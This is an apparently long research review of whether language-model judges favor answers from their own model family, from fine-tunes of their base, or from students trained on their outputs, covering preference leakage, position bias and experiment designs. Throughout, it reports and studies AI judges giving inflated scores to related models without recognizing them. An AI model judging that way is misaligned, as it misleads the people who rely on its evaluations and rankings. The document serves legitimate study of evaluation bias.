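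Three researchers then compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One researcher's labels failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 had complete data from all four judges. For those pairs, the family coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it.

This check is weak because adding the human verdict could hardly change the coefficient. Every pair went to one judge from each family, so the answer that humans preferred was no more likely to meet a judge from its own family than the other answer was. A more informative check would be to see which side humans took when the judge from a candidate's own family disagreed with the judges from other families. If humans sided with the family judge, the extra support might reflect that judge being better at assessing its family's answers. The judges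 as a group matched the humans on only 57.1% of the 266 pairs, so either side could often have been wrong.

Predictability explained much more of the preference for the judge's own family. Text from that family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token under the judge, compared with −1.38 for text from other families. These values correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their statistical model, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer from the judge's family then had 12% higher odds of being preferred, down from 35%, and this remaining advantage was still statistically significant.

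The 61% is not the share of family preference caused by predictability, because coefficients in this type of model can change when a new factor is added, even without a causal link. Something else could make a family's text both more predictable to the judge and more appealing. The measurement also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. Unlike predictability, a general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices.

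Position had a large effect. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, with rates of 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Random indecision can't account for rates above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, regardless of content, changes the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

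When swapping the order reverses a judge's verdict, each side gets half a point. This scoring removes position bias, but it also removes any family preference the judge had on that pair. The average lift was 21.1 points among pairs with the same verdict in both orders. That figure probably overstates the general effect, because it excludes pairs on which judges were undecided and gives more weight to steadier judges such as Qwen. Across 72 ways of analyzing the data, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The lift fell to 3.7 points when the researchers left out the Qwen judge. The evidence that the effect is positive in these four families is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

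### GPT and Claude judges, and the disagreement over Llama

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used scores instead of pairs, and humans instead of other judges as the reference. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source, and three trained annotators scored each answer too. The researchers fitted this equation, with a further adjustment for each quality:

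judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

The baseline accounts for how strict or lenient each judge is, and β measures how closely a judge's ratings follow human judgments. The family bonus applies only to other models in the judge's family, so self-preference can't inflate it.

GPT and Claude judges gave a bonus to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude v2. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bonus these judges gave their own answers.

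This method has a weakness similar to that of comparing families under a single judge. It adjusts for quality only through the human scores, and the annotators' agreement beyond chance was low (0.28 on average, where 1 is perfect). Any difference in quality that the humans missed is counted in the family bonus, which makes judges from strong families look biased. The GPT and Claude families included the strongest models, and Llama and Mistral the weakest. But missed differences in quality can't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated Claude v2, an older and weaker model. The family bonus also remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with ratings from a separate family of models, and when they removed the two weakest models.

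Llama is the only family in both studies, and its results conflict less than they seem to. Its lift in the pairwise comparison was the smallest of the four, at 3.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.0). Part of that lift may come from the other judges, because a vote for one family's answer counts against the other family in the pair. If Llama's judge had no family preference and each of the other three gave its own family 6.4 extra points, taken equally from its three rivals, each would take about 2.1 points from Llama. Llama's judge would then look 2.1 points more generous to Llama than the others, leaving 1.3 points of the lift unexplained, well within the margin of error. Under the same assumption, the other three families would have lifts of about 7.8 points, close to the observed values.

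Scoring each answer separately avoids this side effect, because a high score for one answer doesn't lower the others. But it leaves less room for a bonus when most answers already score near the maximum. The model versions also differ: Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested Llama 3, and Awuni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers unusually harshly, especially for faithfulness, so it was unlikely to favor other Llama models. The two studies suggest that Llama judges have a weak family preference at most.

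### Other tasks and newer judges

The effect also varies between tasks for the same family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared large models as judges of feedback written by smaller models, again with the candidate held fixed. The Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and the Llama judge gave its own family 2.6 points more. The Qwen judge gave its own family 2.8 points less, although the Qwen judge in the four-family study had favored its own.

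Judges seem to show little family preference on tasks with short factual answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used Llama and Qwen models to judge answers taken from a passage of text. The judges favored their own answers only slightly, and answers from other models in their family even less.

Results for newer commercial models are mixed. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in which models translate text into another language and back, included judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. After adjustment for response quality, only the Google judge clearly favored its developer's models. The judges did not favor their own exact model more than their developer's models in general, which fits the idea that judges respond to something that models from the same developer share.

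In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three judges score nine models' work on 178 real user requests to a scientific assistant, with the models' names hidden. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second, while the other two ranked Luna fourth. Family preference would produce this pattern, but this is a single case, and Luna's work may have merited the higher rank.

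In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of the inner workings of neural networks. Gemini scored written descriptions higher than GPT-5.4 did, by 0.10 for those by GPT and 0.07 for those by Gemini, so it was slightly more lenient toward GPT than toward its own family. On a separate measure of accuracy, each judge gave its own family a slightly higher score than the other judge did. None of these differences changed the ranking much.

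In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process both images and text write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each candidate's general popularity, they found that LLaVA-1.5 scored two of its successors 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than expected. The successors had inherited training data or components from earlier LLaVA models, so in this case the family name reflects shared material.

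Four models built on Qwen also tended to favor one another, even though they came from different developers. Of the 12 scores they gave each other, nine were higher than expected, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. But Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have different developers and no known common base. Sharing a developer is therefore only a rough predictor of which models will favor each other.

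### Different readings of the same trait

A judge can be biased toward models from its own family without flattering them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures a model's "personality", such as how polite or confident its answers are. A judge model compares two answers and decides which has more of a given trait. One test compared two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on answers to 500 prompts by ten models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. It covered 40 traits and used GPT-4o's answers as the baseline. A model's score for a trait ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means about the same as GPT-4o.

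The researchers needed to separate family bias from general disagreement between the two judges. They calculated

family contrast = (average gap between the two judges on one family's models) − (average gap on GPT models)

where each gap is Gemini's score minus Claude's. Both judges are outsiders to the GPT models, so the GPT gap shows how the judges differ in general. If each judge gives its own family higher scores, the contrast is positive for Gemini models and negative for Claude models.

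For the use of bold and italics, for example, Claude Haiku's scores for Claude models were 0.14 higher on average than Gemini Flash's, a gap of −0.14. Its scores for GPT models were 0.11 lower, a gap of +0.11. The contrast for Claude models is therefore −0.25, the largest for that family.

Averaged over all 40 traits, the contrasts were only +0.025 for Gemini models and −0.016 for Claude models. Both averages have the sign expected from family bias, but larger contrasts in opposite directions partly cancel out in them. Ignoring sign, the typical contrast was 0.111 for Gemini models and 0.073 for Claude models. The largest was +0.54, for Gemini models on the trait of giving conclusions without full reasoning.

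That trait is hardly desirable. Claude Haiku rated the Gemini models above GPT-4o on it, whereas Gemini Flash rated them almost equally, so the Gemini judge favored the Gemini models less than the Claude judge did. Some of the differences between judges therefore seem to come from different interpretations of what a trait means. Findeis and colleagues say they can't distinguish a preference for one's own family from an interpretation of the trait that happens to match that family's style. They recommend confirming any difference between families with a judge from another family.

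### Do models recognize their relatives?

Recognition could cause family preference only if judges can identify text written by models in their own family. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* as part of what they call interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to identify what it is interacting with. Nine models from five families answered mathematical, coding, writing and ethical questions. The same or other models then read a single answer and chose its author from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "cannot identify".

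The researchers concluded that models reliably identify their own family. For GPT models, however, a habit of answering "GPT" would produce nearly the same result. Two of the nine authors were GPT models. A model that always answers "GPT" finds all of their texts, but only 2/9 of its answers are right. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, would be

2 × 1 × 0.22 / (1 + 0.22) = 0.36

The GPT models scored 0.34 on GPT texts and 0.02 or less on every other family's texts. With the answer options in random order, they scored 0.36 on GPT texts and at most 0.07 on the others. Shuffling the options rules out a habit of picking the first one, but the models may still have favored a familiar name. Choi and colleagues also report that many models identified over 90% of their own family's texts, but a model that always named its own family would score 100% on that measure.

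The Claude models showed some ability to recognize which family wrote a text, but they were barely better with Claude texts (0.42) than with GPT texts (0.41). A model that divided its guesses evenly between the two names would score about 0.31 on each. In a more detailed test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never correctly named Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Haiku was public before Sonnet's training data ended.

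Familiarity with a model's published text seems to matter more than belonging to the same family. The models were right about the author 33.8% of the time when it was a model released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. The reasons they gave could also apply to almost any author. For example, Llama 3.3 attributed a summary by Claude to Llama because it was concise and formal. Bai and colleagues later found that newer models also tended to guess GPT or Claude.

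There is little evidence that the older open models in the four-family study could have recognized text from their own family. A simpler explanation for their preference is that they favor predictable text. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at naming the developer whose model wrote a text, but they recognize text from their main rivals about as well as text from their own developer's models.

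### How the choice of judges changes the outcome

Family preference can affect results even when it is small. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each of the four families as a reference. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from the reference. The average lift of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard. The median gap was 1.09 points. A lift and a leaderboard gap are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that close rankings may depend on which models judge.

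Replacing judges changes close verdicts even without favoritism, so favoritism doesn't explain all of the 18.5%. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2–13.4% of the outcomes. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the reference 58.3% of the time, but Gemma's tendency to pick the first answer probably accounts for most of that disagreement.

A panel of judges from different developers can reduce this bias. Koyama and colleagues combined five image-capable judges from different developers and weighted their scores to match human opinions. The combined scores showed close to zero average bias toward individual candidates. They matched human opinions slightly better than GPT-4o's scores alone on one set of captions and slightly worse on another. But a panel is balanced only for the families it includes, so a candidate with no related judge may be at a disadvantage against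 one that has a related judge.

Mixing families also doesn't guarantee independent opinions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes did not reliably improve on single judges, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Judges from different families still did so when they shared a prompt. Comparing judges can't detect a bias they all share, either. *M-GATE* gives the example of a preference for phrasing typical of language models, which would raise the scores of every model on the panel without making any of them look biased toward its own family.

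## Does the preference extend to fine-tunes of the same base and to models trained on each other's outputs?

Several experiments show judges favoring models trained on their outputs, sometimes strongly. There is much less evidence that judges favor fine-tunes of their own base. Such a fine-tune inherits weights from the judge's base but may never have trained on the judge's text, while a model trained on the judge's outputs may share no weights with it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines "inheritance" to cover both relations, but its experiments test only training on another model's outputs.

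### Students judged by their teachers

Preference leakage is a judge model's bias toward models trained on the outputs of a model related to the judge. It matters because developers often use one strong model both to write training examples and to grade the models trained on them.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as teachers, and each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned one base model separately on each set of answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher. They did this with two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and avoided chat models because those may already have learned from another model's text. The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers compared the students' answers in pairs.

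For two students i and j, whose teachers are judges i and j, the leakage score is

score = ½ × [(W(i,i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j,j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

where W(i,i) is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and A(i) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student.

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

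When there are no ties, the formula reduces to

score = d / (4A(1 − A))

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and A is their average. If the students are evenly matched, the denominator is close to 1 and the score is simply the gap between the judges, here 18.3 points. Both judges may contribute to that gap. If they lean toward their own students equally, each contributes about nine points. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much stronger. At an average win rate of 80%, the score is 1.56 times the gap.

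The only systematic difference between the two students in each comparison is the text they were trained on. They started from the same weights and judged the same answers, so neither the base model nor answer quality can explain the gap.

The table gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
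|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Llama 3.3 shows almost no leakage when paired with GPT-4o or Claude, but a lot when paired with Gemini, so Gemini may be the source of most of the leakage. If each score is the sum of the two models' separate leanings, the first three rows imply a leaning of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama with the Mistral students, and 24, 4 and −2 with the Qwen students. In a small human check, three annotators compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority verdict, Gemini again favored its own students most and Llama least.

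The Claude pairs fit this arithmetic less well. Gemini and Claude should together score at least 20% unless Claude undervalues its own student, but they scored 12–15%. Another possibility is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write similarly, so their students' outputs differ too little for the judges to show a strong preference.

The large scores are reliable for these particular models. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored between 23.4% and 35.4% on all 14 base models that Li and colleagues tried, from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Smaller bases tended to give higher scores, though unevenly. When the researchers trained and tested a Qwen3 8B student in Chinese, the score was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

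Small scores are less reliable because they can shift with the wording of the judges' instructions. Rewording them raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the GPT-4o and Llama score from −1.5% to 4.5%. The results also come from only four teachers. A judge's preferences could match its students' style by coincidence, and reducing that risk would require testing more teachers rather than more questions or bases.

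### Relatives of the teacher

In practice the judge is often a relative of the model that wrote the training text rather than the same model. Li and colleagues tested several such relations with Mistral 7B students and with judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training text | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
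| The writer had learned from the judge's text (same prompts) | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text (different prompts) | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

For the second and third rows, a Mistral student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote new answers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Mistral on them. This new student never trained on the judge's own text, yet most or all of the leakage remained. It also remained when the second round used different prompts, so the new student wasn't just repeating answers the judge had written. The differences between 19.3%, 22.3% and 23.6% probably mean little, given how much the instructions alone can move a score.

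With judges from the same series, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score fell to 8.9%, though GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8%, which may not differ from zero. Older judges are less decisive, and a judge that decides some pairs by chance will show a smaller gap. But this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because even if both older judges had decided half of the pairs at random, a score of 23.6% would have fallen only to about 12%.

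These results suggest that a shared developer matters less than shared text. A judge from an older series by the teacher's developer showed almost no leakage, while two rounds of training on another model's outputs barely weakened leakage. Both findings come from one pair of companies and one base model, so they don't show that this holds in general.

How the teacher influences the student also matters, because the teacher's judgments pass on much less of what it prefers than its written answers do. In a separate experiment, the researchers first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then applied preference tuning in which the teacher only picked the better of two answers and wrote none of the text. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, without any training, gave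 a score of −2.7%.

Developers usually mix text from several sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's 30,000 answers with human writing or text from various other models, keeping 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the original answers. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Leakage without recognition

A judge might favor its students because it recognizes them. To test this, Li and colleagues asked each teacher whether a given text came from a model trained on data the teacher had produced. They also showed the teacher two texts and asked which one came from its student, a task in which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

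| Teacher | One text, yes or no | Two texts, pick the student's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

No teacher model could reliably identify its own student's text. Gemini, which seems to favor its students most, picked the wrong text more often than the right one. Llama 3.3 chose wrongly in 70% of pairs, more often than chance would explain, so it may have distinguished the two texts but misidentified which was its student's, as the base version of Llama 3 8B did with its own text.

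The students' answers differ in ways that are easy to learn. When the researchers trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on 80% of the answers, it identified which of the three students wrote each remaining answer with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The comparison with the teachers shows that the students' answers carry marks of the teacher, and that a judge can favor those marks without being able to identify whose they are. This is the strongest evidence that a preference for related models does not require recognition, at least not the kind a model can report. The comparison doesn't show that BERT is inherently better at telling the students apart, because the teachers had no labeled examples.

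Some of the marks are stylistic. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 served as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
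| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini by about half, but the score for Llama 3.3 and Gemini by less than a quarter. The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the original 17.5, so they must overlap. A rewrite that targets style presumably also changes some format and wording, and makes all the answers sound slightly more like Qwen's. The score that remains after each rewrite could come from style that the rewriter missed or from something in the content.

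Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher on programming and writing. Li and colleagues also sorted the judges' stated reasons and found less leakage for completeness than for vaguer criteria such as fairness.

### Leaderboards and remedies

Evidence from outside these experiments is weaker. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and LMArena, which uses human votes. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the judge itself ranked one place higher. With 41 models in the comparison, shifts of about one place could easily be due to chance.

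The researchers also tested remedies on pairs of answers with human verdicts, using GPT-4 as the judge. They measured bias as the rate of errors in the favored model's favor minus the rate of errors against it, so zero means the two rates are equal. The bias was 17.8 without any remedy, 18.3 with a warning against favoritism, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only a correction fitted on similar cases with known answers reduced it substantially, to 7.3. The paper describes the pairs in two different ways, one of which includes GPT-4's own answers, so these figures may mix leakage with self-preference.

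### Judges and candidates built on the same base

In all of these experiments, the judge and the student had text in common but no known shared weights. Few experiments have tested models with shared weights and different text.

The closest group comparison comes from the image-captioning study by Koyama and colleagues, in which four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of them higher than expected. If each score were equally likely to be above or below expectation, nine or more would be above about 7% of the time. The models also come from two Qwen generations, which may not share weights. Qwen2.5-VL and Eagle2 use language models from the Qwen2.5 generation, while Molmo and LLaVA-OneVision use Qwen2. Only four of the 12 scores are between models of the same generation. Even if all four were higher than expected, at least five of the eight scores between generations would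 be too, which is only slightly more than half.

LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, even though the three models are built on different language models. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-NeXT uses Vicuna 7B, and LLaVA-OneVision uses Qwen2 7B. LLaVA-NeXT did reuse LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and the component that connects the image processor to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. LLaVA-1.5's preference for LLaVA-OneVision therefore looks like a case where the models share training text but not a base. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL the lowest score in the study, 3.25 standard deviations below expectation.

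Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared a base model directly with its own fine-tune. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 points relative to the outside judges, while the chat version overrated its own by only 0.2 points. The base model's result may not reflect a preference for itself over its fine-tune, because base models are poor judges, and a judge that guesses will seem to overrate itself whenever its answers are the weaker ones. The comparison also cannot show whether models prefer their relatives in general, since that would require a third, unrelated model.

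In the self-recognition experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of fine-tuned copies, but this comparison did not test whether judges favor models related to them.

Claims of authorship are more suggestive. In the persona experiments by G., the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B claimed its base model's summaries about as confidently as its own, while denying that it had written the human ones. However, there were only about 30 summaries of each kind, and the comparison included no text from another developer's base model, which the chat model might also have claimed. A model could also claim a text without rating it highly.

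A shared base does not necessarily make one model's writing familiar to another. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) used short stories written by the published training stages of two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Zephyr, and compared how well each finished model and its base predicted them. The finished OLMo 2 predicted the base model's stories less well than the base model did, by 0.434 nats per token, or 54% higher perplexity. On stories from the preference-tuned stage, the finished model's perplexity was 43% lower than the base model's. Results for the intermediate, supervised stage fell in between, and Zephyr's stages came in the same order.

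Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the base model predicts its own samples well. But the supervised and preference-tuned stories also became more familiar with each stage of training, even though neither of the two OLMo 2 models used for the measurement had written them. Some of the change came from general chatbot style, which was also familiar to the other family's finished model. Subtracting that part left most of OLMo 2's change and a little under half of Zephyr's.

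Sibling models thus seem more familiar to one another the more post-training they share. This agrees with G. and Lindsey's observation that base models lack the entropy signal. This familiarity doesn't show that siblings favor one another, because each judge in the story experiment read only stories by the other family.

A model's base influences its preferences as a judge. A reward model is a judge trained to give numerical scores, usually starting from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama rank words about values differently from those built on Gemma, and traced the difference to the base models. Two judges with the same base may therefore share some preferences before any fine-tuning. This doesn't establish that they prefer each other's answers, since a model doesn't necessarily write the kind of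 answer it prefers as a judge.

### The same training text on different bases

If shared text matters, training two unrelated base models on the same text should make each favor its own answers over the other's less. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on UltraChat, a public collection of synthetic conversations. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's. Self-preference fell from 10.5 points to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The developers' chat versions of the two models, which were trained on different data, overrated their own answers by 6.1 and 7.6 points.

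The shared training probably reduced the bias by making the two models' answers more alike. It could also have reduced the bias by making the models better judges, which the experiment did not rule out. The researchers attribute the remaining bias of one or two points to differences from pretraining, but a bias that small is within the error of their reference judges, so it may not exist.

The more recent *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of preference and found neither. The study fine-tuned two small models, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Both were trained on scenarios and answers written by Claude Sonnet 5, in sets of 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples, and each resulting version answered 200 new scenarios. The five judges included larger Granite and Qwen models, each related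 by name to one of the fine-tuned models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, related to the model that wrote the training data.

To test for family preference, the researchers compared the gap between the two students' scores from the Granite and Qwen judges with the gap from Gemma 4 31B, an unrelated judge. Across seven criteria for each judge, five of the 14 differences favored the judge's own family, but none of those five was statistically significant. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction, with the Qwen judge 0.050 less favorable than Gemma to the Qwen student's correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

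The test for the training text was whether Claude's scores rose relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the students learned from more of Claude's examples. On correctness, Claude's lead over GPT grew by 0.109 for the Qwen student but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite student. No criterion showed the expected relative rise for both students.

These results are evidence against a large effect in this setting, but they don't rule out a small one. The intervals for family preference often included a bonus of 0.03 or more, about the size of the favoritism that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured in GPT-4o and Claude. The test of training text was also limited because every student had learned from at least 1,000 of Claude's examples. If a student picks up Claude's style from the first thousand, more examples won't change the scores much. When scoring correctness and completeness, every judge also had Claude's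 original answer as a reference, which could make all of them favor answers like Claude's.

### Crossing base and training text

No published study appears to have varied a shared base and training on another model's outputs fully independently. Appendix material in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Reward models tended to favor answers from the model they were built on, even when grouped by the source of their training data. Training on data from Tulu, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also raised the preference for Tulu's answers. These results could reflect two separate influences, but many of the reward models started from a model that had already been through post-training, so they shared more than a pretrained base with the model whose answers they favored.

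A cleaner experiment needs two unrelated base models, A and B, and two sets of training answers, 1 and 2, written by different teachers for the same prompts. Fine-tuning each base on each set produces four models. Every model then judges the answers of all four. The table shows what each judge shares with each candidate:

| Judge | Candidate A1 | Candidate A2 | Candidate B1 | Candidate B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
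| A1 | Itself | Base | Text | Neither |
| A2 | Base | Itself | Neither | Text |
| B1 | Text | Neither | Itself | Base |
| B2 | Neither | Text | Base | Itself |

To estimate the effect of a shared base, take the judges A1 and B1, which learned from the same text, and have them score A2 and B2. Each judge then faces one candidate with its own base and one that shares nothing with it. Writing S(A1, A2) for the score that judge A1 gives candidate A2,

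base effect = ½ × {[S(A1, A2) − S(A1, B2)] − [S(B1, A2) − S(B1, B2)]}

Subtracting within each bracket removes the judge's general strictness, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes the difference in quality between the candidates. Suppose A1 gives A2 a score of 7.4 and B2 a score of 6.9, while B1 gives them 7.0 and 6.9. The brackets are 0.5 and 0.1, so the base effect is half their difference, or 0.2 points. The other 0.3 points of A1's preference for A2 come from A2's better answers.

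The effect of shared text follows the same pattern, with two judges that have the same base:

text effect = ½ × {[S(A1, B1) − S(A1, B2)] − [S(A2, B1) − S(A2, B2)]}

The estimates for the effects of a shared base and shared training text both exclude models' scores for their own answers, so self-preference cannot inflate them. The remaining judges and candidates provide a second estimate of each effect. Training every model twice, with the examples in a different random order, would give each judge a near-copy with the same base and training text. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for the near-copy's answers would show whether being the same model matters beyond having the same base and training text.

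Two bases would not be enough for a general conclusion. If judges built on A happen to prefer short answers and models built on A happen to write them, the formula would show a positive base effect. Even if preferences and writing habits were unrelated, such a match would occur for about half of all pairs of bases. Only a consistent result across many bases would distinguish an effect of the shared base from chance, and the same is true of teachers.

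The judges would also have to be competent, which small fine-tuned models often are not. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a check that would work here, requiring each judge to prefer an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of pairs. All their judges passed when asked which story was better, but every post-trained judge failed when asked which was more creative.

Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Li and colleagues trained both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on the outputs of each of four teacher models, producing eight students. They used only outside models as judges and compared only students with the same base. Having the eight students judge one another would give a first estimate of how a shared base and shared training text each affect preference, although the two bases differ in size as well as origin.

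## Is the cause shared style and predictable wording?

Shared style probably explains part of the preference, but judges also respond to what an answer says. When researchers changed the wording of answers, the judges' preference for their own answers usually shrank but didn't disappear, and in one experiment it grew. Most of this evidence concerns a judge's own answers, so it applies only indirectly to related models.

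In the preference leakage experiments, the students differed only in the text they had learned from, which could have taught them a way of writing, a set of opinions, or both. Paraphrasing is a practical way to separate the two. A faithful paraphrase can remove style, such as word choice, sentence length, formatting and tone. Values are the preferences that still affect the judge's ranking when the wording is held constant. For example, if one answer recommends an apology and the other a lawsuit, they will still disagree after faithful paraphrasing.

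The two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If style is the cause | If values are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| An outside model rewrites both answers in one style | The preference disappears | The preference remains |
| An outside model rewrites only the judge's own answer | The preference weakens | The preference remains |
| An answer the judge disagrees with copies the judge's style | The judge favors it | The judge rejects it |

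Both causes can operate at once, in which case rewriting the answers in a common style would reduce the preference without eliminating it. Shared factual errors also survive paraphrasing, so a preference that remains after rewording may come from a value or from a belief about facts.

### From likely wording to higher scores

The most developed version of the style explanation is based on predictability. Related models learn from similar text, so they produce similar wording, and each assigns a high probability to what the others write. If judges also give higher scores to text they assign a high probability, they will favor their own answers and those of related models without having to recognize either.

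There is good evidence that related models can predict one another's text well. Awuni and colleagues studied four families and found that judge models gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Post-training also makes text more predictable to models from other families. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that Mistral's base model had 7–9% lower surprisal per token on stories from OLMo 2's post-trained stages than on stories from OLMo 2's base model. OLMo 2's base model had 24–25% lower surprisal per token on Zephyr's post-trained stories than on stories from Zephyr's base model.

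It is less certain that judges reward predictable text. Ohi and colleagues and Stureborg and colleagues had reported signs of such a bias earlier in 2024. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, then proposed that it explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared two models' answers to the same request. Eight of the models then judged pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as

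bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer when humans prefer it) − (how often it picks the other answer when humans prefer that one)

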